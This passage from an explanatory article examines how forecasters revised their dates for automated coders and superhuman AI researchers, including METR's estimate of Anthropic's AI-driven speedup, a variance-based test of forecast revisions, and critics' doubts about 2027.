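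Lifland set his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model was "too confident" in giving a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035, and lowered these to 60% and 80%. The AI Futures Project also made clear for the first time that its dates assume progress as fast as technically feasible. Previously, only some of its forecasters had assumed this.

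The evidence changed again in November, after METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports METR's finding that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this gives the estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast.

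Lifland and colleagues used this figure in several calculations of when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of their uplift gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027. They also ran the existing model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. But the model had treated such a speedup as very unlikely, and the group had not worked out why it was wrong, so the few simulations that matched may be a poor guide to what comes next. The group called its analysis of the error highly preliminary.

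The table groups the published forecasts by milestone. A dash marks a forecast published as a median or a single probability, without an interval.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Cotra | 2020 | 2052 | 2031 to after 2100 |
| | Cotra | 2022 | 2040 | – |
| Automated Coder | Lifland | December 2025 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2027 to 2085 |
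| | Lifland | April 2026 | Mid-2030 | – |
| | Lifland | August 2026 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| | Kokotajlo | January 2026 | Late 2029 | – |
| | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – |
| | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| | Halstead | August 2026 | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | About the end of 2028 | – |
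| | Lifland | Before November 2026 | About 2030 | – |
| | All the authors | November 2026 | 2027 | – |
| AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work | Kokotajlo | April 2025 | 2028 | – |
| | Kokotajlo | January 2026 | December 2030 | – |
| | Lifland | April 2025 | 2031 | – |
| | Lifland | January 2026 | January 2035 | – |
| | All the authors | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | – |

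### How far a date should move

People sometimes treat any change of date as an embarrassment. But forecasters ought to change their dates when they learn something, and a stated range implies a limit on how much they should expect to. Call the arrival date *T*. The law of total variance says that

Var(*T*) = E[Var(*T* | new evidence)] + Var(E[*T* | new evidence])

The left side is the square of the forecaster's stated spread, measured as a standard deviation. The first term on the right is the variance she expects to have left after seeing the evidence, and the second is the variance of her revised mean date. Neither term can be negative, so the second can't be larger than the left side. A coherent forecaster therefore can't expect her mean date to move by more than the spread she states now, when both are measured as standard deviations.

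Suppose a forecaster's distribution is a bell curve with a 90% interval of 2030 to 2040, which gives it a standard deviation of about three years. If she then moves her mean by eight years, either she was unlucky or her range was too narrow.

This test needs some adjustment for real forecasts, because forecasters publish medians, and a long late tail can make the standard deviation very large. Lifland's December 2025 range ran to 2085, and a log-normal curve fitted to it has a standard deviation of over forty years, so almost no revision could fail the test. The logarithm of the wait, counted from the date of the original forecast, is more informative. The law holds for that quantity too, and if the curve is log-normal, the average logarithm of the wait equals the logarithm of the median wait.

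Lifland's median for an Automated Coder moved from 6.5 years after the starting date to four years by August 2026, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations in his original forecast. This calculation assumes that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, in which the 10% point is 1.28 standard deviations below the median. His original 10% point was 1.5 years. The natural logarithms of 1.5 and 6.5 differ by 1.47, so one standard deviation is 1.14. The logarithms of 6.5 and 4 differ by 0.49, which is 0.4 standard deviations.

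| Forecast | 10% point | Median | Later median, from the same start | Movement in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, transformative AI, 2020 to 2022 | 11 years | 32 years | 20 years | 0.6 |
| Lifland, expert-level AI, 2021 to April 2025 | 15 years | 39 years | 10 years | 1.8 |
| Lifland, Automated Coder, December 2025 to August 2026 | 1.5 years | 6.5 years | 4 years | 0.4 |

Lifland recalled that in 2021 he roughly shared Karnofsky's view at the time, which gave AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. The table measures spread using only the early half of each distribution. This makes the test stricter, because all three distributions had longer late halves. If we average the two halves of Lifland's 2021 forecast, the movement falls from 1.8 standard deviations to about 1.1.

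None of these revisions is too large for its stated range, but the November forecast comes closer to the limit. If a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, an Automated Coder, which is an earlier stage, should also arrive by then. Lifland's median wait for an Automated Coder would then have fallen from 6.5 years to two or less in eleven months. That is a shift of at least one standard deviation, about as much as he should have expected over the whole wait.

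A narrower forecast would have failed this test. If Lifland had kept his December median of mid-2032 but given only a 10% chance of arrival before 2030, his August revision would have been 1.3 standard deviations and his November revision more than 3. The very wide range he actually gave was about as wide as his later revisions required, though a reader could have mistaken it for evasiveness.

One forecaster's record can't settle whether the ranges were right. A coherent forecaster will sometimes learn something surprising and move by two standard deviations. Without assuming a shape for the distribution, we can say only that this should happen no more than a quarter of the time. Dozens of separate series could show a pattern, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead work together and react to the same reports, so their three series provide little more evidence than one. The forecasts' conditions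 also changed, since they didn't all assume the fastest feasible progress until August 2026. And any forecaster can stay within two standard deviations by giving a wide enough range, whether or not the range is any good.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, Lifland lists medians for Kokotajlo that moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022 without ever moving later. They then moved later at every revision from February 2025 to January 2026. A coherent forecaster can't expect new evidence to move her mean earlier, because if she did, she should already have moved it. Repeated revisions in one direction may mean that Kokotajlo adjusted too slowly, or just that the new evidence happened to favor the same direction each time.

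In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about November. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in a document released six weeks before METR's report. Mowshowitz thinks people who moved their dates by years when METR confirmed the speedup had ignored evidence they already had.

### When ranges should narrow

The same equation supports the forecasters who now give narrower ranges. If evidence can move a forecaster's mean, the variance she expects to have after seeing it must be smaller than her current variance. Someone who learns a lot about when an event will happen should make large revisions and then give narrower ranges. For example, a person tracking a storm can give a wide range of landfall times a week ahead and a narrow one on the last day without becoming overconfident.

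The width of a range also depends on how soon the event is expected. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an Automated Coder in August 2026 was 39 months wide, the narrowest in the table. Its near end was five months away and its far end 44 months, about nine times as distant. If all a forecaster knows is that the hazard rate is constant, the far end of an 80% interval is 22 times as distant as the near end. Kokotajlo was claiming to know somewhat more than that, but the interval was narrow mostly because he expected the event soon. Lifland's and Halstead's far ends were more than fifty times as distant as their near ends, so their ranges were proportionally wider than a constant hazard rate gives.

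Whether Kokotajlo's range was justified therefore depends mainly on whether the event is close. The November forecast raises the same issue more sharply. In August, Lifland gave only a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, so suppose he gave a Superhuman AI Researcher 15% by the end of that year. To reach even odds, he needed evidence about six times as likely if such an AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. METR's report may be that strong if a doubling of research speed usually leads quickly to full automation, but it is much weaker evidence if AI can double the speed and then stay stuck for years on the parts that need human judgment. Nobody has seen this process happen before.

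Even in the November forecast, the most confident author gave a 35% chance that AI able to beat top experts would not arrive before 2028.

### Those who still doubt 2027

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison, which would make the recent pace look like a bigger change than it was. The true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's staff saw no obstacle that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but they had no confidence in that conclusion, and their view of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. They gave very little weight to an informal poll in which Anthropic's employees said the latest model made them about twelve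 times as productive.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it would help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon published fuller data of its own and found only a small increase in its rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's. The article quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also called for far more concrete evidence, and of better quality.

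The OpenAI result makes it harder to treat a doubling of speed as the normal effect of today's AI. Anthropic may be ahead, or its index may overstate the speedup. The forecast for 2027 could still be right, because it requires only one company to succeed.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on the work that people inside OpenAI and Google give to AI. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and the ones AI can finish are much shorter. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied, so the gap between the forecasts and the data is widening. Naam couldn't include much from Anthropic, which has not released comparable data. The forecasters who expect 2027 rely mostly on Anthropic, so their best-documented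 critic is mostly using data from different companies.

Some people had expected much less than METR reported. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had put the chance of Anthropic's "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6%. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates Kokotajlo had used in August, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. If METR is right, Greenblatt underestimated the speedup, but that alone doesn't show he was wrong about when AI will be able to do the rest of the work.

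Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline and not just a real possibility, since small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a great deal. His own odds for 2027 are a little under even. He has also said he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slows AI down and nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher exists by the end of 2028.
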